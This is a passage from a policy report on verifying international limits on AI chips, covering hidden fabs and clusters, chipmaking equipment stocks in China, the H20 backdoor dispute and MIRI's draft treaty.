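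Counting memory would be more useful in the short term. If the 200,000 hidden chips used Chinese HBM, they would need more than 80 per cent of the supply Epoch AI thinks Huawei can get in 2026. By 2028, when Chinese HBM may support about a million H100-equivalents a year, the same number of chips would need a tenth of the supply. A state could also avoid HBM by using ordinary memory, as Huawei probably has for one version of the Ascend 950. That version moves data at 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with 4 for the HBM version.

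AI may make secret chip production easier. Better design software could get more computing power out of the same transistors, and AI could do the work of some engineers who might otherwise reveal a secret plant. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests that the leading design software companies could restrict their software to legitimate users, and that foundries could do the same with the technical files needed to design chips for their processes. Neither measure would stop a state that had its own software and foundry. But AI can't replace the lithography machines, and engineers still have to test each process change on real wafers, which takes time.

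### Hidden owners and hidden plants

A fab doesn't have to be secret to be outside foreign control. SMIC is widely known to make AI chips, but no foreign government can enter its plants or close them.

Huawei's own fabs are less transparent. In 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association warned that Huawei might be buying and building fabs under other companies' names, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Builds Secret Fab Network to Avoid U.S. Sanctions*. This could help it buy machines, since export controls apply to named companies, and SemiAnalysis notes that they don't cover all of Huawei's fabs. Xataka's *Huawei está levantando un imperio de semiconductores* cites an estimate that Huawei now operates at least 11 fabs with allied companies. It also includes satellite images, taken between 2022 and 2025, of the construction of one that Huawei shares with the memory company SwaySure.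 Since it is easier to find these buildings than to learn who owns them or what they make, a facility register should list every building that could make AI chips, whoever owns it.

No secret fab making AI chips is publicly known. The nearest known case is a laboratory in Shenzhen where former ASML engineers built a prototype of a Chinese EUV machine. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes how recruits received identity cards in false names and had to use those names even with colleagues they already knew. The machine nearly fills a factory floor. The engineers finished it in early 2025, but the public learned of it only that December, from people who knew about the project. A Huawei executive has since confirmed that China is developing EUV machines, without giving a date. The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but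 people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

The case shows that a state can keep a large project secret for a while, and insiders may eventually reveal it. Foreign intelligence agencies may have known earlier. A production fab would be harder to hide than a prototype, because it would need regular deliveries and have to send its wafers somewhere for packaging.

### Machines that China already has

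Equipment controls aim to stop a state from getting the machines for a new fab. The Netherlands has blocked EUV sales to China since 2019 and sales of the best DUV machines since 2023. China responded by stocking up on the DUV machines it could still buy. It spent more than $13 billion on them between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Hindustan Times cites an estimate that Chinese fabs now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023.

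These machines need regular servicing. American toolmakers may not service equipment in China's advanced fabs, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still can, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would press the Dutch and Japanese governments to ban this servicing and the sale to China of the DUV machines it uses to make advanced chips. Congress has not decided whether to include the bill in the annual defence bill.

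Ending the service would probably slow Chinese production, but it has drawbacks. A lithography specialist quoted by Hindustan Times expects that the machines would then pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese manufacturer that could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart to learn from them. A ban on servicing would also make a later register of the machines harder to check, because visits by ASML's engineers are one of the few ways for outsiders to learn where the machines are and how heavily the fabs use them.

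Used machines are another gap. Reuters found that auctions in China were still selling older ASML lithography equipment in October 2025. It also found that the builders of the EUV prototype salvaged parts from old machines and sometimes bought through chains of intermediaries. As with chips, a register of machines would have to track each one through resale until someone witnessed its destruction.

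China has also begun to make its own immersion DUV machines, which can print advanced chips. State-owned Aishengna planned to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. The machines need more testing and are far from matching ASML's. But Aishengna has no website and has published nothing about its operations. If a single machine can support a small hidden fab, inspectors would have to count Aishengna's machines as carefully as they count chips.

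### Chips that already exist

Hiding old chips is much easier than hiding a fab. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to show how little outsiders know about where the world's AI chips are. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them. Another 1.12 million were in China with owners it had not identified, and 3.36 million belonged to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners elsewhere. Epoch AI had located sites holding about 15 per cent of the total, but it looked only for large data centres and used only public sources, so a government could find many more.

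Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of these 4.5 million chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit holds only if the known owners report honestly. A government could order its own cloud companies to hand over chips for a hidden cluster and declare them broken.

A state could also keep parts instead of finished chips. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, according to Epoch AI, and Huawei had nearly three million dies from TSMC. A state with stored dies and memory needs only a packaging plant, not a secret fab, to make new AI chips. The first declarations under an agreement should therefore include loose dies and memory stacks.

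Cankaya's *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* suggests using TSMC's production records as a baseline. If TSMC published a hash of the records now, any later change to them would be detectable, even one made by an employee with access to the database. Inspectors could then compare the number of chips made with the number declared. The comparison would show how many chips were missing but not where they were, and it would not cover chips made by SMIC.

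### Why the search for small clusters fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten ask which controls would stop working as AI developers learn to do more with fewer chips. The search for hidden clusters would fail before controls on production. Counting new chips doesn't get much harder, because they all come from the same few plants even if a violator needs only a small number. A secret fab gets easier to hide as it shrinks, but Koopmanschap and Barten argue it will always be larger and more conspicuous than the cluster it supplies.

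Cooling equipment is the main clue for satellites, and it changes with size:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling | Where else it is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Rare on so small a building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43 per cent of American commercial buildings |

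In the one open study that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a program that examined satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and none below. They acknowledge that a single study can't establish the smallest detectable site, and that intelligence agencies may do better. But nobody was trying to hide the data centres in the study. They think that if a state did try, even hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out. A state might put one underground or inside a factory. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether one could work under the sea, and whether its heat or noise would reveal it.

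How much chips outside the system matter depends on the agreement's limit on training runs. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban runs of more than 10^24 operations. At 40 per cent of its top speed, an H100 does about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 1,000 of them would reach the limit in about a month. Satellites would probably miss a cluster that small. Other proposals set the limit at 10^27, which 100,000 H100s would take nearly ten months to reach. A cluster of that size is much harder to hide, but the higher limit would also permit far more powerful AI.

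Some forbidden work needs even less computing power. Scher cites a finding that developers could have produced about half of the innovations in the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the computing power of fewer than eight H100s. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

### Putting the clues together

None of these methods is reliable enough alone, but investigators can use a weak clue from one to decide where to try another. Suppose memory makers' records show 100,000 missing HBM stacks, and ASML can't locate two of its machines. Satellite analysts could then look for new buildings near the plants where the parts disappeared, and investigators could ask who had left those plants recently. Inspectors would need this evidence to choose which site to visit, because they can't search every factory in a large country.

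Financial records can reveal where chips are. In November 2026, Bloomberg found one of Nvidia's most powerful server racks in Shanghai because its owner had offered it as security for a $14 million loan, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang*. The bank's filings gave the serial number, which reporters looked up in a public warranty database. A secret government project would be harder to find this way because it wouldn't need a bank loan.

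Human sources are probably the best way to detect a secret fab, because a fab needs far more specialists than a small data centre. Scher proposes large rewards for whistleblowers and asylum for them and their families. A similar American reward programme for financial crime has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests interviewing researchers, perhaps with their own government overseeing to prevent abuse by foreign inspectors. But few researchers would report a secret government project in front of a government official. Human sources are least useful for finding small clusters, because a few trusted technicians could run 1,000 chips.

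### Building fabs under an agreement and then leaving

A state could join an agreement, build its fabs openly, accept every inspection and then withdraw. There is a precedent in nuclear arms control. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

If a state withdrew with a fab that could process 10,000 wafers a month, it could make the equivalent of about 107,000 H100s a month. This assumes that it had enough memory, and that the chips, yield and packaging losses were the same as in the hidden fab above. Other governments would have some warning, since the first new wafers might take eight months to become finished chips. But wafers already in production would be ready sooner, and the state could stockpile dies before withdrawing.

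The strict limits on equipment sales in the draft by Scher and colleagues are meant to prevent states from making AI chips outside the system. They could work for a country that has to import its chipmaking machines, but would do less to restrain China, which already has hundreds of them and is learning to make its own. An agreement could also cap the number of advanced fabs, or keep stocks of memory and finished dies low, so that a state that left the agreement would take longer to build up its computing power.

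The notes to the draft on the website If Anyone Builds It mention a stricter alternative, a ban on making any new AI chips. Permitted uses would then lose the benefits of new chips, and inspectors would still have to check that the fabs had closed or were making other products. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests using satellite images and electricity data to confirm that a fab has shut down. But a fab that kept its machines could start again after the state withdrew. Removing the lithography machines would delay a restart for longer, if inspectors watched them being destroyed. Baker warns that a state could secretly divert machines even from the site where it was supposed to destroy them.

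## Would rival governments accept such a system, and who would run it?

Few of these checks would work unless governments that distrust one another consent to them. One reason they might refuse is that one country's safeguard can look like a backdoor to another, as a dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip shows.

### China's complaint about the H20

In April 2025 the United States stopped Nvidia from selling the H20 chip to China without a licence, then relented in mid-July. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in the chip and submit supporting documents. According to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the regulator said American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips. It also claimed that American AI experts had revealed that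 Nvidia's chips already had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown.

The regulator's claim about the lawmakers was accurate and referred to the Chip Security Act, which members of both houses of Congress had introduced that May, according to Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip*. But the regulator did not name any experts or describe any test of a chip in its statement. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely, as CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips* reports. Even China's official news agency described the security problems as allegations in its English account, Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). Chinese law does not normally treat a summons as a penalty, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons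 Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025).

Security may not have been the only reason Chinese officials steered companies away from Nvidia. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, had said that renewed sales would keep China "addicted" to American technology, according to Quartz. Officials who heard that had a reason to discourage purchases whether or not the H20 had a backdoor.

American officials had approved large sales of the more powerful H200 to China, but in August 2026 Nvidia told American regulators that it had sold only a small quantity there because the Chinese government restricted such sales, as Gândul's *Cea mai valoroasă companie de cipuri din lume, Nvidia* reports. By November Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed H200s to China, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks*.

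### Is a disclosed feature still a backdoor?

At the time of the summons, Nvidia's head of security, David Reber, wrote that there is "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's AI chips can reportedly be tracked*. He distinguished backdoors from optional software that the user controls, such as the feature for finding a lost phone.

Nvidia's location software fitted that description while it was optional, but China's regulator still asked whether such features could serve as backdoors, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. TecnoAndroid explains that the part that runs on the customer's servers is open source and only reads data. Unlike a hidden circuit, it therefore lets the owner check what it collects, and it has no command for switching the chip off.

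However, the owner has less control than it first appears. The software sends its data to a service that Nvidia runs, and the chip signs the data with a certificate that Nvidia builds in during manufacture, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026). TechRadar reports that foreign neoclouds must now install the software, partly so that Nvidia can verify identities and locations during American government inspections.

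Software that an owner runs for its own purposes can also reveal more than the owner intends. In October, the Israeli security company Lava found 32 B300 chips through open monitoring tools, which were no secret, on the network of China Telecom, a Chinese state-owned company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

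A disclosed feature that the owner controls differs in kind from a backdoor, but it does little to stop an owner who wants to cheat. A treaty safeguard has to keep working even when the state that owns the chip wants to switch it off. That state will therefore always have a mechanism in its data centres that someone else controls. Whether it accepts this will depend on who that is and whether its rival has to accept the same.

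Harack and colleagues describe a similar problem with permissive action links, the locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union. But when it considered sharing sensitive nuclear control technology with Pakistan, Pakistan's government feared that the United States could use it to block the country's own weapons, and no method available at the time could confirm or rule this out. Jointly designed monitors are attractive because a state can avoid some of this risk by building a safeguard itself from a shared design.

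### Three ways to run the checks

The United States could continue to impose checks through its exports, the countries that supply chips and chipmaking machines could agree on common rules, or a treaty could include China.

| | American export rules | Agreement among supplier states | Treaty that includes China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the keys | Nvidia and other chip designers | The designers, or several governments with a share each | Each side holds its own, or both must combine their shares |
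| Who inspects whom | American officials and Nvidia inspect foreign buyers | Suppliers inspect one another's plants and their customers | The United States and China inspect each other, and both inspect other members |
| What a state gains by joining | Access to American chips | A say in the rules, and less fear that another supplier will take its lost sales | Evidence about its rival's chips, and permission to own and make AI chips |
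| Main gap | Chips made in China | Chips made in China | States that refuse to join |

One advantage of American rules is that they already exist. They work as long as buyers have no good alternative to American chips, but they give China no reason to cooperate. After the November 2026 rule on remote access, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). China's foreign ministry called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that one country applies its laws to companies in another, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*.

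Other countries bear some of the cost. Nvidia has reportedly told foreign cloud companies that at least 51 per cent of their revenue must come from outside China (Udinmwen, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, 2026). In the Malaysian state of Johor, Chinese companies lease about 65 per cent of data-centre capacity (The Korea Times, *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*, 2026). If an operator there also earned 65 per cent of its revenue from Chinese customers, it would have to give up almost half of that business, or nearly a third of its total revenue, to meet the threshold unless it found customers elsewhere.

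An agreement among suppliers would need at least the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Scher and colleagues cite two precedents. During the Cold War, members of a Western committee called CoCom coordinated their controls on exports, including semiconductors, to communist countries. The Nuclear Suppliers Group still coordinates export controls on nuclear technology. The main weakness of such agreements is that one careless member can undo the work of the rest. In the early 1980s, for example, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway broke CoCom's rules by selling the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers.

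Each supplier would also want to keep control of its own licences. When the Netherlands announced controls on more of ASML's machines in March 2023, the trade minister's letter to parliament said they were necessary for national and international security and did not name China. Justifying the controls this way leaves the Dutch government free to differ with Washington over particular sales. China could also put pressure on individual suppliers. It has previously banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and suspended that ban only until late November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

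Suppliers could also share control of the licences that keep chips running. Harack and colleagues describe cryptographic methods that split the power to sign licences among several governments. If five governments each hold a share and all five must sign, any one of them can veto a licence, and an attacker can block all future licences by destroying one share. If any three can sign, the system still works after losing two shares, but three governments can act against the wishes of the other two.

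Only a treaty with China would open SMIC's plants to foreign inspectors. It would also be the hardest to negotiate, because China would expect the same access to plants that serve American companies.

### How MIRI's draft agreement would work

Scher and colleagues would divide the work between two bodies. The Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would set policy by consensus and pay the regular budget. The Coalition Technical Body would run the system day to day, with separate divisions for tracking chips and monitoring plants, checking how chips are used, and controlling research. The council would appoint the technical body's director-general for four years and could recall them. If delay posed a security risk, the director-general could immediately change the limits on training runs or unmonitored clusters, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's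 approval. Either council member could veto a decision of the technical body.

The trade rules favour members:

| What is sold | To a member state | To an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Normally approved, with tracking | Normally refused |
| Machines for making AI chips | Only if the whole council agrees | Normally refused |
| Other advanced chips, and machines for making them | No restriction | Only if the technical body authorises it |

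Members would announce any planned transfer of AI chips, even a domestic one, at least 14 days ahead. The technical body would have to approve the transfer, and inspectors could watch it. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member states, though the notes on If Anyone Builds It suggest that members could forbid this too. A state that joined could own and make AI chips under supervision, while one that stayed out could face sanctions and, if it appeared to be working towards superintelligence, attempts to disrupt that work.

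The technical body's power to halt production at plants it cannot monitor might be weaker in practice than on paper. If inspectors reported that they could not monitor a SMIC plant, China could apparently veto the finding. China could also veto a finding that monitoring at TSMC was good enough to restart production, and the United States could veto a similar finding for SMIC. The text would need to specify which decisions a member can't veto when its own interests are at stake.

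The draft would also let the council disable chips remotely if nobody could verify how their owner was using them. China's regulator objected to this kind of feature in 2025, but China would have a reason to accept this version, because the council acts by consensus and could not switch off Chinese chips without China's consent. The same rule would make the switch useless against either of the two most powerful members, so it would mainly be a threat to everyone else.

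### Verification without a new institution

Harack and colleagues take no position on whether an agreement should have its own institution. Two governments can inspect each other directly, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the INF Treaty. National regulators can check their own companies while outsiders check the regulators, which is roughly how international rules for civil aviation work. States can also send groups of experts to assess one another, as members do in the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering.

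Governments under inspection would probably prefer to rely on their own regulators, which could keep trade secrets within the country, while inspecting governments would prefer to see the evidence themselves. For AI chips, the inspecting governments have the better case, because the inspected state may itself be cheating. Washington would give little weight to a Chinese regulator's certificate that SMIC had hidden nothing, and Beijing would treat an American certificate for Nvidia the same way.

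A bilateral arrangement would also be awkward, since most of the important plants are in neither country. Harack and colleagues think institutions are most useful when three or more states have to follow complicated procedures together. That suggests setting up a small permanent office to keep the registers and schedule visits, even if the inspectors work for their own governments.

Control of licence keys matters as much as the choice of institution. If a state issues licences for its own chips while its rival watches, it can leave the agreement with all its chips working. If the rival issues them, a state that leaves could lose the use of its chips, but the rival gains power over the state's computers. Harack and colleagues compare an arrangement where each side licenses the other's chips to nuclear deterrence, in which each side accepts that the other can harm it. They also suggest placing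 some chips in neutral countries, where a state that quit could lose them. The two sides could gradually increase the number of chips they place there, at the same pace.

### Dependence on Taiwan

Any system that covers most AI chips depends on Taiwan. China claims the island as its territory and would not accept it as an equal party to a treaty. A war or blockade could also halt production and inspections.

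Scher and colleagues offer a good solution to the problem of Taiwan's legal status, modeled on its nuclear inspections. Taiwan is outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but has said it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States. Their proposal for chips does not represent Taiwan's position, and it would require more of Taiwan than the nuclear arrangement does. Taiwan would have no seat on the initial council, yet China might be able to keep Taiwan's most important industry closed.

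Taiwan's government has taken its own steps against diversion. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to its list of companies that exporters need a licence to supply, and in August 2026 nine people were under indictment there over illegal exports of B300 chips to China, according to Tom's Hardware. It is much less willing to give up its position as a manufacturer. In October 2025 its vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, rejected an American proposal to split chip production equally between the two countries. Moving production elsewhere would make the supply chain less vulnerable to a war but would also give inspectors more plants to visit.

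### Lost sales and rival suppliers

President Trump has raised the commercial objection that if the United States doesn't sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion in a single quarter when it lost the right to sell the H20 freely, TRT World reports. Tracking could add to the losses if buyers switched to chips that don't report to an American company.

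The H200 weakens this argument, because China restricted purchases of the chip even though the United States offered to sell it. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that licensed chips were not moving in September 2026. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, attributed the shortage of orders to China's efforts to build its own chips, and judged the country to be "probably many years behind" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China would probably pursue its own chips with or without tracking. The objection is stronger for buyers in places such as Malaysia and Brazil, who want American chips but may come to resent the conditions. A treaty would reduce the problem, because Chinese suppliers would have to accept the same checks and could not advertise chips without them.

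### Power, spies and cost

A system that can find and disable AI chips gives great power to whoever runs it. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse parts of their agreement, but argue that the alternative is worse because a private company might build superintelligence and leave between one and ten people in control of it. That argument will persuade governments that take the prospect seriously, but it will do less to reassure a smaller country whose immediate worry is that Washington and Beijing would decide how many AI chips the world may make. Shared licence keys would address that worry more directly, as would extra seats on the council, which the draft agreement permits.

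A register of chips could also be used as a list of targets. Scher and colleagues see this as an advantage, since members could more easily disable the chips of a state that broke the agreement, but a defence ministry would see a danger. For military chips, Harack and colleagues suggest sealing inspected hardware in shipping containers, which the owner could then move to secret locations while sensors inside continued to report. An inspecting state might still locate a container by setting off a small earthquake and noting when the sensors registered the tremor. Harack and colleagues suggest shielding and less precise sensors as countermeasures, and call the whole idea highly speculative.

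Intelligence agencies would target the inspectorate itself. In January 1999, American officials told the New York Times that American spies had worked undercover on United Nations inspection teams in Iraq. In April 2018, the Netherlands expelled four Russian intelligence officers for trying to hack the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. The best protection is to collect less data, for example by keeping logs at the plant and giving inspectors only hashes. Harack and colleagues mention barring people who must see sensitive data from working for any government or leading AI company for several years. A stricter option, having these people live in isolation for years, seems unworkable to them in most cases.

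Inspectors' salaries would be a minor expense. At $300,000 each, 600 resident inspectors for 20 advanced fabs would cost $180 million a year, or 0.2 per cent of TSMC's revenue in 2024. The restrictions in MIRI's draft would require far greater sacrifices. Scher and colleagues concede that they would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead and hurting industry and financial markets. They consider this worthwhile because they regard even a 10 per cent risk of human extinction as unacceptable. A government that thought the risk was tiny would disagree, but it could still want to know how many chips its rival had. Counting chips doesn't require a ban on large training runs, and Scher and colleagues suggest starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions later.

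### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but so far they have made only general promises. They signed nothing at their talks in May 2026, according to Stan. In September they agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House called the channel the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November.

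At a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Xi called for the United States and China to keep AI under human control, according to Chinese state media cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent said Xi and Trump had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. No written statement from the talks included that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

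The day after the meeting, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no details, KJZZ reports. He has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. That position would be very hard to reconcile with MIRI's plan, which includes foreign inspectors and a Chinese veto. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the political will for the plan did not exist.
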